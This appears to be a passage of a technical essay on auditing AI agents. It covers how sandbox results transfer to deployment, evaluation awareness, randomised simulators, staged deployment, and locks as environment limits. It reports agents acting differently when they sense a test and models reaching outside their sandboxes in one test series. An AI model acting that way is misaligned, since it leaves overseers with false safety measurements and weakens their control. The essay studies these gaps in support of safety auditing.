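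Tests can make agents look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

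This seems to conflict with the drop from 34% to 7%. One possible explanation is that the added sentence, which mentioned agent behaviour, also hinted at the test's purpose. The models also differed, so the two results may not generalise to each other.

Even when developers detect test awareness, they may not know how it affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, an auditor cannot correct a rate measured in a sandbox for it.

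If the probabilities of the agent's actions also differ between sandbox and deployment, by at most $\alpha$ in total variation at each step, the transfer bound becomes $H(\eta+\alpha)$. A policy that turns back in front of grey walls and walks on between white ones has an $\alpha$ of 1, so the bound does not limit the outside rate, even if the sandbox reproduces the building's transition probabilities exactly.

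### What the remedies address

| Remedy | Missing state | Different probabilities | Merged states | Test detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied sandboxes | If a variant includes it | Within the range of variation | No | If the variants change the relevant signs |
| List of known hazards | For listed hazards | No | For listed hazards | No |
| Staged deployment with recording | Yes, once the agent reaches it | Yes, if it is common enough to appear | If the recording can tell the states apart | If monitored use looks like ordinary use |
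| Limits on the environment | For states beyond the limit | For states beyond the limit | For states beyond the limit | For states beyond the limit |

Some designers vary sandbox properties such as friction, layout or the behaviour of doors from one run to the next. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 corridor episodes and each time draws the door's chance of opening from between one in a million and one in ten, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The agent would enter the hazard state about nine times on average, compared with 0.001 times in the original sandbox. This would reveal the danger, but only because the auditor thought of varying the door, and nine in 1,000 is not an estimate for any real building.

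*SPiDR* (2025) uses the disagreement among randomised simulators to bound the distance between simulated and real transitions. This bound is reliable only if the simulators vary in the ways that reality differs from them. If the wall at cell 99 is solid in every simulator, their disagreement there is zero, even if the real wall is not solid.

Wagenmaker and colleagues encountered this limit when training a robot arm to push a puck to the edge of a table. In simulation, they varied the table's friction and added noise to the observations, but the trained policy still failed on the real robot. Further training on the real robot also failed in all six attempts. They then trained 15 policies to behave in varied ways in the simulator and used them to collect data on the real robot. With this data, the robot learned the task in all six attempts.

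The exploration policies were not strictly reward-free, because their training included some task reward, but they pushed the real puck often enough to be useful even though the simulator was too inaccurate for the precise task. This is moderately good news for an auditor, because it suggests that a sandbox may predict roughly where an exploring agent ordinarily goes. However, the probability of a rare accident can depend on exactly the details that the sandbox gets wrong.

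A list of known hazards helps with missing and merged states. The auditor can build each listed hazard into the sandbox, check that it gets its own entry in the log, and start episodes beside it. For the driving agent, the auditor would move an ambulance past the sensors and compare the record with that of an ordinary van. The list does not show how often the agent will meet a hazard outside the sandbox, and it does not help with unlisted hazards.

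Staged deployment tests the agent in the environment where it will be used. If 30 episodes outside the sandbox never reach a dangerous state, the hitting probability is at most 9.5% with 95% confidence. This bound is as tight as the sharper transfer bound at $\eta = 0.001$ with unlimited sandbox episodes. However, if the door opens in one episode in ten, 30 episodes will include three accidents on average. A person must therefore be able to intervene in the early stages, and the record should include interventions and near misses as well as harm.

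Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a way to learn more from such supervision. An expert watches the agent in the real environment and corrects unacceptable actions. The method then trains a classifier to predict other blind spots from features the agent already has, such as the size or colour of a vehicle, so the agent can ask for help in similar states. In two simulated games, it predicted blind spots better than simpler methods. The method fails if the dangerous states share no feature that the agent's sensors can record. Expert demonstrations can be less informative than corrections, because a skilled driver may never enter the situations where the agent would go wrong.

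Recording is useful only if someone finds the relevant part. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in its review of the incidents with real systems and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth. Axios also reports that two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which events to record, and they should test whether their search finds planted examples.

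Limits on the environment, by contrast, do not depend on predicting the agent. A lock on the corridor door keeps out every policy, whatever the colour of the walls and however often the door would otherwise open. A barrier around a permitted area also keeps the agent away from hazards outside it that nobody has listed, while separate locks cover only the known hazards. The barrier gives no protection from hazards inside the permitted area.

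Instructions to the agent are not limits of this kind. According to 杨, models in the Siren tests reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the prompt described the sandbox and its rules. But these instructions act on the policy, so they could be less effective in situations unlike the tests. Anthropic says in the same report that such measures do not replace a correctly configured sandbox.

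A limit can also fail, as the unintended internet access shows, so the auditor has to test it where it will be used. This is often easier than testing the agent. If a lock holds in 3,000 independent attempts to open it, its failure rate is at most about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The agent can try the door only once per episode, so the same bound applies to its hitting probability for the hazard, even if the door would always open when unlocked. Getting the same assurance by watching the agent outside without a lock would take 3,000 episodes in which it never reached the hazard, and each episode would risk harm.
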